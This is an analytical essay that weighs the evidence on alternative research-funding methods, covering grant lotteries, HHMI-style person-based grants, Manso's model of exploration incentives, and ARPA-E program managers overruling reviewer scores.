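The unit's own data help answer this. In a trial where applicants reviewed each other's proposals, the average scores of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean more agreement. Roughly speaking, 40% of the variation in average scores reflected differences on which reviewers would agree, and the rest was noise. If both parts follow a bell curve, the probability that the higher-scoring of two applications really is the better one, by the reviewers' common standard, is

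$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap between their average scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of average scores across applications, $\rho$ is the reliability, and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal probability.

If average scores have a standard deviation of one mark, the probability that the higher-scoring proposal is better is 55% for a gap of 0.2 marks, 72% for one mark and 88% for two. A gap of 0.2 marks is therefore only slightly more informative than a coin toss, but a gap of one mark is useful evidence. There is no natural point at which a difference starts to count, which supports Coe's objection to any particular cutoff. Small differences still deserve little weight, because a gap of 0.2 marks corresponds to an expected difference in merit of only 0.08 marks. A funder that tosses a coin in such cases loses almost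 no expected merit, and gains little apart from the panel's time. The same arithmetic is a reason to prefer odds that rise gradually with the score, as in the Clipped Linear Lottery, to an equal-chance pool with a sharp cutoff.

Scores may also contain more information than studies of funded projects suggest. Mutz and colleagues cite an analysis of the Austrian Science Fund in which the correlation between reviewers' ratings and research output was 0.26 among funded proposals. The correlation rose to 0.49 when the analysts used a statistical model to estimate what the rejected proposals would have produced. The second figure depends on the model, since nobody carried out most of the rejected projects, but it is a reason for caution about wide draws, which ignore differences in score across much of the range.

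Mutz and colleagues also propose collecting better evidence with a doubly randomized preference trial. The trial first splits participants into two groups at random. People in one group choose between a jury and a lottery, while people in the other are randomly assigned to one of them. This design can separate the effect of the lottery from the effect of the kind of people who prefer it. That matters if the British Academy's experience is typical, because a lottery that attracts hundreds of new applicants changes the pool of proposals before any are chosen.

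## Funding people instead of projects

A lottery changes which proposals win, but applicants still have to describe a project that reviewers will accept. A person-based grant drops most of that requirement because the funder chooses a researcher, mainly on past work. The best-known example is the investigator program of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation for biomedical research. Much of the argument for such grants relies on one comparison between HHMI investigators and scientists on ordinary NIH grants.

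### HHMI and the R01

The working paper *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares funding people with funding projects, roughly as the two worked in the 1990s and early 2000s. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso published a revised version in 2011.

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A described project | A scientist whom a university has nominated |
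| Length | Typically three years | Usually five years (three for junior scientists, seven for senior ones) |
| Changing direction | Limited room until renewal | Encouraged |
| Review for renewal | At least three months, with a long list of accomplishments | Six weeks, with five papers, a short plan and an oral defence before outside experts |
| If renewal fails | The money stops | Two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other support |
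| Feedback between reviews | Little or none | Annual meetings with other investigators |

Capecchi's experience illustrates the R01 column. His NIH reviewers opposed his gene-targeting project, and he later wrote that without strong data in time, his NIH funding "would have come to an abrupt end". HHMI investigators published an average of 29 papers in the five years after appointment, but the renewal packet is limited to five, so the total number matters little.

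HHMI's tolerance applied mainly to the first review. Azoulay and colleagues found that 15.5% of investigators lost their appointment at the end of the first term and 28.3% of the remainder at the end of the second, so about four in ten had gone after two terms. Publications made no measurable difference to the first decision. At the second, each additional paper among the most-cited 1% was associated with a renewal chance about five percentage points higher. That estimate comes from only 60 people, but the difference between the two reviews fits the investigators' impression that their first reviewers mostly wanted to see new projects with uncertain payoffs.

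The contrast between R01 grants and HHMI appointments is weaker today, and was never absolute. The blog Nintil, in a critique of the evidence for person-based grants, notes that fewer than one in ten R01s now run for three years or less. Five years is normal, compared with seven at HHMI. R01 holders also spend part of their money on other ideas, study sections consider the applicant's reputation, and HHMI looks at nominees' plans. Nintil's guess is that NIH funding goes 80% to projects and 20% to people, and HHMI funding 30% to projects and 70% to people. Many HHMI investigators also hold R01s, because the appointment does not cover the full cost of a laboratory.

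### Why tolerating failure should encourage exploration

The theory behind the comparison comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). In its model, a worker either succeeds or fails in each of two periods. They can use a conventional method whose chance of success they know, try a new method whose chance they don't know, or do no work. The new method looks worse at first, but a success with it would show that it is better than the conventional one. Economists call trying the new method exploration and repeating the conventional one exploitation.

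Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound it succeeds 80% of the time, and if it is unsound it never does. Its chance of success in the first period is therefore 40%, and one success proves it sound and raises the chance to 80%. A researcher who tries it, keeps it after a success and goes back to the conventional method after a failure can expect

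$$0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.02$$

successes over the two periods, against 1.00 from using the conventional method twice. Manso's general condition for exploring to pay is

$$E[p_2] \;\ge\; p_1 - \frac{p_1\,(E[p_2\mid S]-p_1)}{1+E[p_2\mid S]-p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the conventional method's chance of success, $E[p_2]$ is the new method's expected chance at the outset, and $E[p_2\mid S]$ is its expected chance after one success. In the example the right-hand side is 0.385, so the new method's 0.40 only just qualifies.

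The advantage is so small that the terms of the grant can easily reverse it. The table shows how many credited successes the researcher can expect under five sets of terms, assuming both methods take the same effort.

| Terms | Conventional method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Funded for both periods and free to switch | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Funding ends after a failure in the first period | 0.75 | 0.72 |
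| Must keep to the chosen project in both periods | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Learns the first result too late to use it | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Only success in the second period counts | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A researcher who loses the grant after one failure should choose the conventional method, even though the funder would get slightly more from exploration. The same is true of a researcher who has to continue a failed project because the grant pays for that project. Azoulay and colleagues prove in an appendix that, more generally, anyone who would explore on a project grant would also explore on a person-based one, and some people would explore only on the person-based one.

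In Manso's model, rewarding only late success favours exploration most. It also discourages idleness, because someone who did nothing in the first period would have only the conventional method to use in the second. Under his best contract for motivating exploration, a person who fails early and succeeds later can earn more than one who succeeds early and fails later. The threat of dismissal deters slacking but also pushes people toward the conventional method, and either effect can be stronger.

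Longer grants help too. If the example ran for five periods and the researcher tried the new method only once before settling on whichever looked better, the expected total would be 2.88 successes against 2.50, an advantage of 15% instead of 2%. Manso adds that a team should explore more than a lone worker because everyone can use what one member finds out. The same reasoning suggests that a funder who cares about a whole field should want more exploration than individual scientists would choose.

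In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, recipe, colour and price. The previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district in a letter and said he had never tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell in the school district with a quite different recipe.

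| How participants were paid | Ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods only | 80% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |

Each group had about 50 people, enough that the gap between the top and bottom rows is very unlikely to be luck. The fixed-wage result is a warning against giving scientists money with no conditions. These participants explored a good deal but less methodically, and only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on late profits. When Ederer and Manso told another group on the late-profit contract that poor early results would end the experiment, only 45% found the best location. Promising a payment to those cut off early raised this to 65%, which is some support for HHMI's two-year phase-out.

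The lemonade experiment was designed with the best strategy in an untried location, so exploring was always the right choice. Exploring is often the wrong choice in research, and an experiment of this kind can't show how often. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other institutions began repeating the experiment in March 2025 and planned to finish in April 2026.

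### The 73 investigators

Azoulay and colleagues studied the 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 and who did not leave voluntarily. HHMI had no usable scores for its runners-up, so the team compared the appointees with 393 scientists who had won one of five prestigious prizes for new laboratory heads (the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen scholarships). These prizes were worth about a third of an R01, so the winners still depended on NIH funding.

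The HHMI investigators started with a stronger record, averaging 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners. To narrow the gap, the team estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their papers, NIH funding, gender, degree, type of laboratory and university. They dropped four investigators who had no comparable prize winner and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They then weighted the remaining prize winners so that those most like HHMI investigators counted most. A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance counted as one person, and one with a 10% chance counted as a ninth of a person.

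The team also used difference-in-differences, comparing how each group's output changed after the appointment date. Their preferred estimate combines the two methods. It weights the prize winners so that their output followed the same trend as the investigators' before that date, and then compares the changes. The percentages below, converted from the paper's coefficients, show how much more the HHMI investigators published.

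| Papers | Unweighted comparison | Weighted comparison | Difference-in-differences | Combined (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 5% by citations | 108% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% by citations | 162% | 126% | 44% | 97% |
| Bottom 25% by citations | 20% | 17% | 21% | 17% |

The claim that HHMI funding nearly doubles a scientist's output of top papers rests on an estimated increase of 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%. The plain difference-in-differences estimate is less than half as large. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the combined estimate of 97% because HHMI investigators were unusually productive just before their appointment. If part of that was a temporary peak, their output would have fallen anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would understate the program's effect. (Nintil mistakenly treats the lower figure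 as less exposed to bias from earlier trends.) Under every method, the gap widens toward the top of the citation range, a pattern that either an appetite for risk or exceptional talent would produce.

The timing fits the theory better. Manso's model predicts a slow start, because exploration reduces output early on. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after appointment, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. When Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this, some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others had been keen to start immediately on a new disease or a new model organism. The New Zealand trial of Explorer Grants followed its researchers for 3.8 years on average, so it would have missed an effect with this timing even if it had included many more people.

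A funder that encourages risk should also see more failures, and Azoulay and colleagues rely on this prediction to argue that HHMI does more than pick good people. They report that HHMI investigators had 35% more flops, defined as papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. This evidence is weaker than the 35% figure suggests. Before any adjustment, the two groups had almost the same number of flops, about 3.5 each. HHMI investigators also published more papers of every kind. In the weighted comparison, flops rose by 37% and all papers by 25%, so the share of papers that flopped rose by only about a tenth, which is well within the margin of error. The increase in papers in the bottom quarter by citations is also too uncertain to count as a finding.

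The measures of changed research topics avoid some of these problems because they are based on what people worked on. They use medical subject headings, as did the novelty measure in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment.

- HHMI investigators worked on slightly newer topics. The preferred estimate makes their subject headings 2.7% younger, which is about seven months on an average age of 23 years. Only two of the five estimates clearly differ from zero.
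- They repeated themselves less. Of the headings on their later papers, 8.5% had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. The measure divides by all the headings used later, so publishing more papers may lower the percentage by itself.
- A slightly wider range of journals cited their work.

All three results point toward exploration, but the differences are small. They do not show that freedom from project review leads scientists into areas that panels would have rejected.

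HHMI investigators who also applied for R01s between 2003 and 2008 got worse average scores than the prize winners, 178 against 162 on a scale where 100 is best and 500 is worst. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence that NIH review discourages exploration, since the HHMI investigators' papers were doing better than the prize winners'. They concede that HHMI investigators may have put less effort into proposals they did not badly need. The adjusted estimates in the paper's table also have the opposite sign from the one reported in its text, so the finding deserves caution.

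Nobody checked whether the highly cited papers were correct, so the usual doubts about citations apply.

### Talent, money and scale

The most serious objection is that HHMI chose people who were about to do better anyway. Its jury read nominees' work closely and judged their plans, and little of what it learned shows up in publication counts. The statistical model used to predict appointments explained only about 16% of the variation. Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers, since skilled and lucky managers can have the same past returns. If HHMI's jury could tell skilled scientists from lucky ones, the lucky ones would be overrepresented among the matched prize winners, whose output of top papers would then fall back, as it did.

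A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that among scientists with similar records, one in five will go on to write three times as many top papers as the others, whatever their funding. If such people made up 80% of the jury's choices, the HHMI group would write 86% more top papers than the matched group, even if the appointment did nothing. If the jury only raised their proportion from 20% to 40%, the gap would be 29%. Difference-in-differences does not remove this bias, because the two kinds of scientist look the same until after the appointment. The evidence on grant panels makes the 40% case more plausible, and that case would explain a good part of the 44% estimate but much less of the 97% one.

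Azoulay and colleagues reply that juries of similar scientists had picked the prize winners, though earlier in the winners' careers. The groups matched well on the novelty of their topics before appointment, so HHMI did not seem to be choosing people who had already started to explore. Scientists also could not apply to HHMI themselves, which limits the chance that adventurous people sought it out. Nintil answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly, and that scientists now apply directly. Azoulay and colleagues admit they can't rule out that the HHMI jury was good at spotting people about to break new ground.

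The second difficulty is that an HHMI appointment brings several things at once. The investigators had a generous research budget on top of their NIH grants, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The appointment also brings prestige, which could attract citations regardless of the work. However, a separate study found that citations to papers investigators had written before their appointment rose only slightly afterwards, so prestige probably explains little.

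Better students are harder to rule out as an explanation. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 future winners of the same early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. A laboratory that attracts the best trainees will produce better papers whatever the terms of its grant. Azoulay and colleagues think the incentives explain most of the difference, but their data cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effects of money and students. A funder could separate them by offering scientists the same fixed sum for five years and randomly assigning them to project terms or to no project.

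Even if the effect is real, it may not hold in a larger program, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge. Only scientists of exceptional promise were eligible, and what suits them may not suit the average grant holder. The detailed reviews take up eminent scientists' time, and the quality of their advice might drop if a much larger program needed it. A public agency also has to spread money across many institutions and defend its choices to politicians, and funding for a project is easier to justify than funding for a person.

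A mathematical model of project selection by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), which Nintil discusses, supports the opposite of HHMI's approach. The funder in that model gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly stopping those that show no promise. The model differs from Manso's because it assumes a fixed supply of projects, whatever the funding rules. In Manso's model, researchers who expect to be cut off after an early failure never propose risky projects. A funder whose applicants already propose bold projects could reasonably follow Vilkkumaa, but one that receives only safe proposals has more reason to try HHMI's approach.

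### Pioneers, Canadian grants and others

One of NIH's own awards for people, the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, pays for up to five years and requires holders to spend at least half their working time on the research. Applicants submit a CV and a broad research plan of about 3,000 words, less than a fifth as long as sample R01 applications. An evaluation that Nintil summarizes compared 35 scientists who won between 2004 and 2006 with matched R01 holders, randomly chosen R01 holders, HHMI investigators and finalists who missed the award. These comparisons are better than those Azoulay and colleagues had, and the finalists are the most useful group.

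The evaluators asked scientists to name their best papers, and 94 experts rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation. Pioneers and HHMI investigators scored highest, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the randomly selected R01 holders. About three-quarters of the Pioneers scored above a level that only a quarter of the matched R01 holders reached. The innovation ratings were almost the same as the impact ratings, so they add little information about whether unconventional work in particular did well. The finalists had slightly weaker citation records than the winners before the awards, so the selection problem is smaller in this comparison but still present.

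The ranking changes once cost is considered, because a Pioneer Award cost about twice as much as an average R01. If NIH had spent the money on randomly chosen R01s, it would have got about twice as many papers and, in most of the simulated portfolios, more citations in total. A Pioneer paper at the 90th percentile did get more citations than an R01 paper at the same percentile. But the top tenth of Pioneer papers is half the size, so this comparison doesn't show which grants would produce more outstanding papers for the same money.

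In an earlier report on the same award, seven of the 21 Pioneers who responded had changed what they planned to work on, and six thought their project had failed. That failure rate is believable for risky work, and the number who changed plans suggests that many scientists use the freedom to change direction when they have it. The same report found that 80% of unsuccessful applicants went on to do at least part of the research they had proposed, and 24% did all of it, with other grants or none. Losing the award may still have delayed or reduced their research. Reviewers had sometimes turned down strong candidates because they expected other funders to support them.

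Canada's main public funder of medical research, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, tried funding people on a much larger scale, spending about C$100 million of its C$600 million annual budget on seven-year Foundation Grants. It then ended the program because the awards were unevenly distributed by gender, field and institution. Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had produced better science, and objects that the funder closed the program without one. The unevenness was a legitimate concern, but it is still unknown whether a public funder can get HHMI's results with ordinary applicants. Comparing research from before, during and after the program could still provide some evidence, if someone compiled the data.

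The NIH institute for general medical sciences runs a broader scheme, the MIRA grant (Maximizing Investigators' Research Award), which supports a scientist's whole program of work. MIRA holders resemble ordinary R01 holders more than HHMI investigators do, so comparing them with similar scientists on R01s would give better evidence about scaling up person-based funding than the HHMI or Pioneer studies can. NIH also spends about a tenth of its budget on scientists it employs directly, who don't have to apply for grants. Nintil quotes Azoulay and Li, who wrote in 2020 that they knew of no evidence comparing that arrangement with grants to outside scientists.

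### Who loses when the record decides

Funders that don't judge projects usually judge the applicant's record instead. HHMI considered only scientists who were tenured or on the tenure track at major research universities, medical centres or institutes. Each institution could nominate about two candidates on average. The jury looked for an independent research agenda and a "big hit", a high-impact paper that the applicant's former mentor had not co-authored. Azoulay and colleagues dropped 45 prize winners as having almost no chance of appointment, and most of them had not published such a paper since starting their laboratories. Foundations had selected all 45 a few years earlier as some of the most promising young biologists in the country.

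At HHMI in those years, women were about 12 percentage points more likely than men with similar records to get an appointment. They made up 37% of the investigators and 20% of the prize winners. Women were at a disadvantage in the Canadian program, so person-based grants do not affect the gender balance in a consistent way. The effect probably depends on how the jury judges a record and who has had the chance to build one.

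Person-based grants can still disadvantage unconventional scientists, because a scientist's record depends partly on the decisions of earlier panels. In the simple model of a strict funding line, a good conventional proposal won 56% of the time and an equally good novel one 37%. If a scientist needs two such grants in a row to build a record that a jury will notice, and each decision is independent, 31% of the conventional scientists succeed and 14% of the novel ones do. The novel scientists' chances are two-thirds as good after one round and less than half as good after two. A person-based grant frees its winners from panels, but many of the scientists whom panels marked down never build the record needed to win one.

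HHMI's jury carried over some of NIH's conservatism directly, because it treated NIH funding as a sign that a nominee could manage a laboratory. But the amount of NIH funding made no difference to the odds of appointment once the analysis accounted for nominees' papers. This limits how much of that conservatism could have reached HHMI through grants alone, though it could still have come through the papers those grants paid for.

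Judging people more personally can help someone with a thin record, but it can also introduce other prejudices. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science program for over 20 years, told his officers to visit scientists at home, talk with them in their laboratories and keep files of candid opinions from colleagues. In a note that Nintil reproduces, Weaver describes a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees but had no job, because he didn't wash and swore so violently that few people would work with him. Weaver used him to show why a funder should weigh personal qualities. The example works at least as well as a warning, because a funder who chooses people by how easy they are to work with may turn down a good scientist for reasons unrelated to the science.

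A funder can rely less on track records by choosing people earlier, before most of them have one, and judging them later. This is close to the approach in Manso's model, where early failure is tolerated and long-run success is rewarded. The funder would make more wrong choices at the start, have to be stricter at the second review, and need enough money to support everyone until then. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, has discussed going further, by drawing lots among researchers or giving every qualified one a share. Equal shares would remove track records from the decision almost entirely, but each scientist would get far less than HHMI pays, and HHMI's results don't show what people do with freedom and a small budget.

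## Giving the decision to a program manager

Person-based grants let researchers choose their projects without a panel's approval. Some funders instead give that choice to a program manager, one of their own employees. The best-known example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military and backed early work on the internet. In 2007 Congress created a smaller version for energy technology, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which opened in 2009. ARPA-E is easier to study because it collects reviewers' scores but lets its managers overrule them, so researchers can compare the managers' choices with the scores.

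### From pitch to portfolio

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review that Congress required, describes how a program manager (ARPA-E says program director) works.

1. A candidate for the job usually proposes a program at the interview. The appointment lasts three years and ARPA-E can renew it.
2. The new manager reads, visits laboratories and holds workshops, looking for a technical problem that neither companies nor other funders are tackling. One of the first managers spent six months doing this for power grids. Blank stares from colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy are supposed to be a good sign.
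3. The other managers try to find faults in the plan. If the agency's director approves it, ARPA-E publishes a call with measurable targets. A 2010 call asked for electric-car batteries costing at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200.
4. Applicants send a concept paper of five to seven pages, which outside experts score. The manager draws up a list of applicants to encourage to write a full proposal.
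5. Other outside experts score the full proposals from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management, and add comments. Applicants can reply to the comments.
6. The manager recommends a set of projects, using the reviews as advice, and may include several approaches to the same problem so that at least one is likely to work. The agency's director makes the final decision.
7. The manager agrees milestones with each team, reviews progress every quarter, and can change the targets or recommend ending the project early.

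DARPA works in much the same way as ARPA-E, but with about ten times the budget and nearly 100 program managers instead of about 15. It doesn't use peer review, out of concern that reviewers mark down truly novel ideas.

Most of the checks on an ARPA-E manager apply before any money goes out. The manager has to persuade colleagues that the program is worthwhile, the director has to approve each award, and a manager with a conflict of interest hands the proposal to someone else. These checks are weaker than they sound, because the program's own manager usually chairs the board that discusses the reviews, and the director follows the manager's recommendation in the vast majority of cases.

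Once a project starts, the manager rates it green, yellow or red each quarter. In the National Academies' data, 55% of these ratings were green and 7% red, and ARPA-E had ended 25 of 440 projects early. But managers often rate projects they chose themselves, and they can change the targets. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, so a green rating doesn't necessarily mean a project is meeting its original aims.

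Managers have usually left by the time the technologies succeed or fail, so nobody holds them to account for the results. Their terms are deliberately short, since people who can't make a career at the agency have less reason to build up a record of safe choices. As a result, 70% of projects change manager at least once. The National Academies found no sign that this did any harm, and projects that changed manager were more likely to file a patent application. The analysis controlled for a project's planned length, but projects that overran had more time both to lose their manager and to file, which may explain the difference.

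Congress is the last check, since it sets ARPA-E's budget every year and could cut it to zero. For that reason, the agency sets aside the full cost of each project at the start.

### One judge against four

A manager can avoid a panel's shared bias but loses the benefit of averaging several people's scores. In the earlier invented example, reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of one point, and reviewers mark unconventional proposals down by half a point. The table gives the chance that each judge ranks the better of two proposals first, assuming a manager's errors are as large as one reviewer's.

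| Gap in merit | The two proposals | Panel of four | Manager without the penalty | Manager with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Both conventional | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| 1 point | The better one is unconventional | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| Half a point | Both conventional | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Half a point | The better one is unconventional | 50% | 64% | 50% |

An unprejudiced manager does better than the panel only in the last row, where the penalty cancels the unconventional proposal's advantage. A manager with the panel's prejudice never does better than the panel and usually does worse. Delegating the decision therefore works best if the manager knows more than a typical reviewer, or combines the reviews with their own judgment, as ARPA-E's managers can.

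### What ARPA-E's managers chose

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the agency's internal records to see what managers did with this freedom. They studied 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each, and combined each reviewer's four ratings into one overall score. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals. The sample leaves out the agency's open calls, where several managers chose together.

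Goldstein and Kearney compared ARPA-E's awards with those each program would have made if it had funded the same number of proposals by mean score alone. Of 165 completed projects, 55% had scored too low to be funded that way. If managers had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been about 69%, the share of proposals that ARPA-E turned down. The managers' choices were therefore much closer to ignoring the ranking than to following it. In the regressions, one extra point of mean score was associated with a chance of selection 19 percentage points higher, compared with 47 percentage points if the agency had funded only the top scorers.

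Managers also leaned toward proposals that divided the reviewers. Take two proposals with the same mean, one scored 3, 3 and 3 and the other 2, 3 and 4. Goldstein and Kearney's model gives the second about a 14-point better chance of selection, though the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 27 points. What seems to matter is having one enthusiast. When they put the highest and lowest scores into the same model, an extra point on the highest went with a 16-point better chance, while the lowest made almost no difference. The result for disagreement lost statistical significance when they dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for a high top score held up. (Whether proposals that divide reviewers have more impact later is a separate question.)

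Some managers said in interviews that they discounted reviewers who were judging work far from their own field or who were known to score harshly. The discounted low scores stay in the data, so these managers will seem to favour proposals that divide reviewers even if they have no preference for controversial work.

Goldstein and Kearney also searched the reviewers' comments for 15 words related to risk and novelty. Among proposals with the same mean score, the chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher if one of three reviewers used the word "creative". But only 2% of the 3,561 reviews, roughly 70, contained it. If the 15 words are treated as independent, the chance that at least one would produce a result this strong by luck is about 7%. "Innovative" and "novel", which are closer to what critics of panels have in mind, did not predict selection after controlling for the score.

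In the word counts, reviewers who called a proposal "risky" gave it higher scores on average, and those who called it "novel" scored it about the same as other reviewers did. ARPA-E asks its reviewers to reward ideas that could transform a technology, so they may have had less bias for program managers to correct than an NIH study section. The comparison can't settle whether they did, because proposals that reviewers call novel may also be better.

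Managers also sometimes depart from the score ranking to build a varied portfolio. The battery program funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. If the five best-scored proposals all take the same approach, a manager who wants variety will fund one or two of them and look further down the list. The lower-scored proposals funded this way may not be bolder than the ones they displaced.

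### How the chosen projects did

Goldstein and Kearney found that projects chosen despite a low mean score did about as well as the rest in the short term. They counted a project as productive if it led to a publication, a patent application or "market engagement", which covers private follow-on funding, a further government partnership, a new company, a stock-market listing, an acquisition or a commercial product. The last two columns of the table compare low-scoring projects with the others, controlling for program, type of organization and initial award size. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

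| Outcome | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Market engagement | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |

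It is therefore fair to report no significant cost, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large cost or a large benefit. The low-scoring projects could be 20 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application, which is almost half the average rate. Projects with a low minimum score were in fact 14 points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any output. But these were two of 15 tests, and at the 10% threshold Goldstein and Kearney used, one or two would be significant by chance.

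Even a larger sample would have the usual gap, as they acknowledge, because the high-scoring projects that managers passed over never ran at ARPA-E and so have no results to compare. Among the projects that managers chose, low and high scorers could have done equally well for two reasons. Managers may have spotted merits that made up for the low scores. Or the scores may be poor predictors of short-term output, in which case managers choosing at random would have produced the same result.

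The effect of selection is also hard to separate from what managers do afterwards. They extended projects by half a year on average and added about $0.2 million to their budgets. If they gave more help to the projects they had taken a risk in choosing, some of those projects' success is due to that help. Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the initial award rather than the final one, which makes sense because the final award depends partly on how the project went.

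Kearney disclosed that he is an investor at The Engine Ventures, which has backed some of the companies that received ARPA-E money. This matters more for the performance results than for the comparison of scores and choices, since a firm like his benefits if people think that ARPA-E picks well. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It began as consulting work for the National Academies' assessment, so the study and the assessment should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

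None of the outcomes shows that a technology worked as claimed or changed how anyone produces or uses energy. According to the National Academies, Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, told the assessment committee that there are "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency seeking transformational innovation. That may be true over a few years, but if it were also true over decades, nobody could say whether the model works, and defenders of DARPA could not cite the internet as evidence that it does.

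### The 2017 assessment

The National Academies' committee used a larger set of proposals and a somewhat different cutoff, and found that 49% of funded projects would have been rejected on reviewers' scores alone. The share ranged from about 30% in some programs to 91% in others, so managers differed a good deal in how they used their discretion or in the choices they faced.

The committee found no signs that ARPA-E was failing, and said that six years was too short to judge an agency whose technologies take decades to reach the market. About half of the funded projects had published papers, 13% had obtained patents, and a quarter had attracted follow-on funding. The data were insufficient to compare ARPA-E's benefits with its costs, or with other uses of the money.

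The committee overstated its evidence on project selection. The National Academies' summary cites "strong and consistent evidence" that the chosen projects have the potential to do at least as well as those a less flexible process would have picked. But the chapter on operations reports that the sample of completed projects was too small for a regression, and the committee had no results from projects managers passed over. The chapter's own wording, that there was no evidence of poorer outcomes, is much easier to defend.

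The National Academies had also recommended creating ARPA-E in their 2005 report on American competitiveness, so they were judging an agency they had proposed. Their assessment appeared during debate over the president's 2018 budget, which Ambrose (2017), in *National Academies Report Affirms ARPA-E's Early Progress*, called a critical time for the agency. Neither fact shows that the committee was wrong, but both are reasons to give its data more weight than its praise. Its most useful recommendation was for ARPA-E to start tracking teams for at least ten years after their funding ends.

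### The NSF's exploratory grants

Program staff may not use the discretion they are given. From 1990 to 2006 the National Science Foundation (NSF) let its staff make small, short grants without outside review through Small Grants for Exploratory Research. According to the newsletter of the Good Science Project, which argues for changes in how agencies fund science, staff could commit up to 5% of the agency's funds this way but used about 0.6%.

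An evaluation based on citations, expert interviews and a survey called the scheme "highly successful in supporting research projects that produced transformative results". This is encouraging, but citations have the weaknesses described earlier, and people may be generous when asked about a scheme that funded their field. The evaluation also covered only the few grants that staff were willing to make. If they saved the power for ideas they felt sure of, another eight grants for each one they made might have been worse.

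The NSF replaced the scheme in 2009 with two others, EAGER for untested ideas and RAPID for urgent work such as research after a disaster. *Science* reported in 2014 that the NSF was spending a fifth as much on EAGER as some senior officials thought it should, apparently because many program officers were uncomfortable deciding without outside reviewers. In 2021 the NSF made fewer EAGER awards than in any earlier year since EAGER was fully running. The number of RAPID awards jumped in 2020, when Congress wanted research on Covid-19, and fell back the next year.

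The Good Science Project blames the agency's culture. Nobody at a science funder wants to be seen opposing peer review, so a colleague's disapproval, or the thought of it, is enough to deter an officer. The RAPID figures fit this explanation, since staff used the power when their superiors clearly wanted them to, but a pandemic also brings in many more suitable proposals. EAGER also excludes work that another NSF program could fund, which must rule out many ideas, and a small grant may take an officer nearly as long to handle as a large one.

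ARPA-E, by contrast, expects its managers to use their judgment and hires them to do so. Every program depends on that judgment, and managers work alongside colleagues who have done the same thing. NSF officers were making exceptions to their usual procedure. A funder that gives long-serving staff a small discretionary budget and changes nothing else should probably expect the NSF's result. Reviews may also help ARPA-E's managers, since a manager who funds a low-scoring proposal can often point to one expert who liked it.

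### How the model fails, and where to look

The easiest failure to detect is program managers not using their discretion. A funder can check how much of the money staff may award at their discretion has been spent, or what share of awards went to proposals that would have lost on score. If either figure is near zero, the managers are only passing on the panel's ranking. The failure is harder to see when a manager makes exceptions only for proposals just below the funding line, which takes little courage and funds nothing that most reviewers disliked.

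The share of awards below the cutoff should be compared with the program's own rejection rate, because a high share doesn't prove good judgment. If a program funds one proposal in ten, about 90% of its awards would fall below the cutoff even if the manager chose at random. The 91% in the National Academies' data could mean that the manager was bold or that the manager ignored the reviews.

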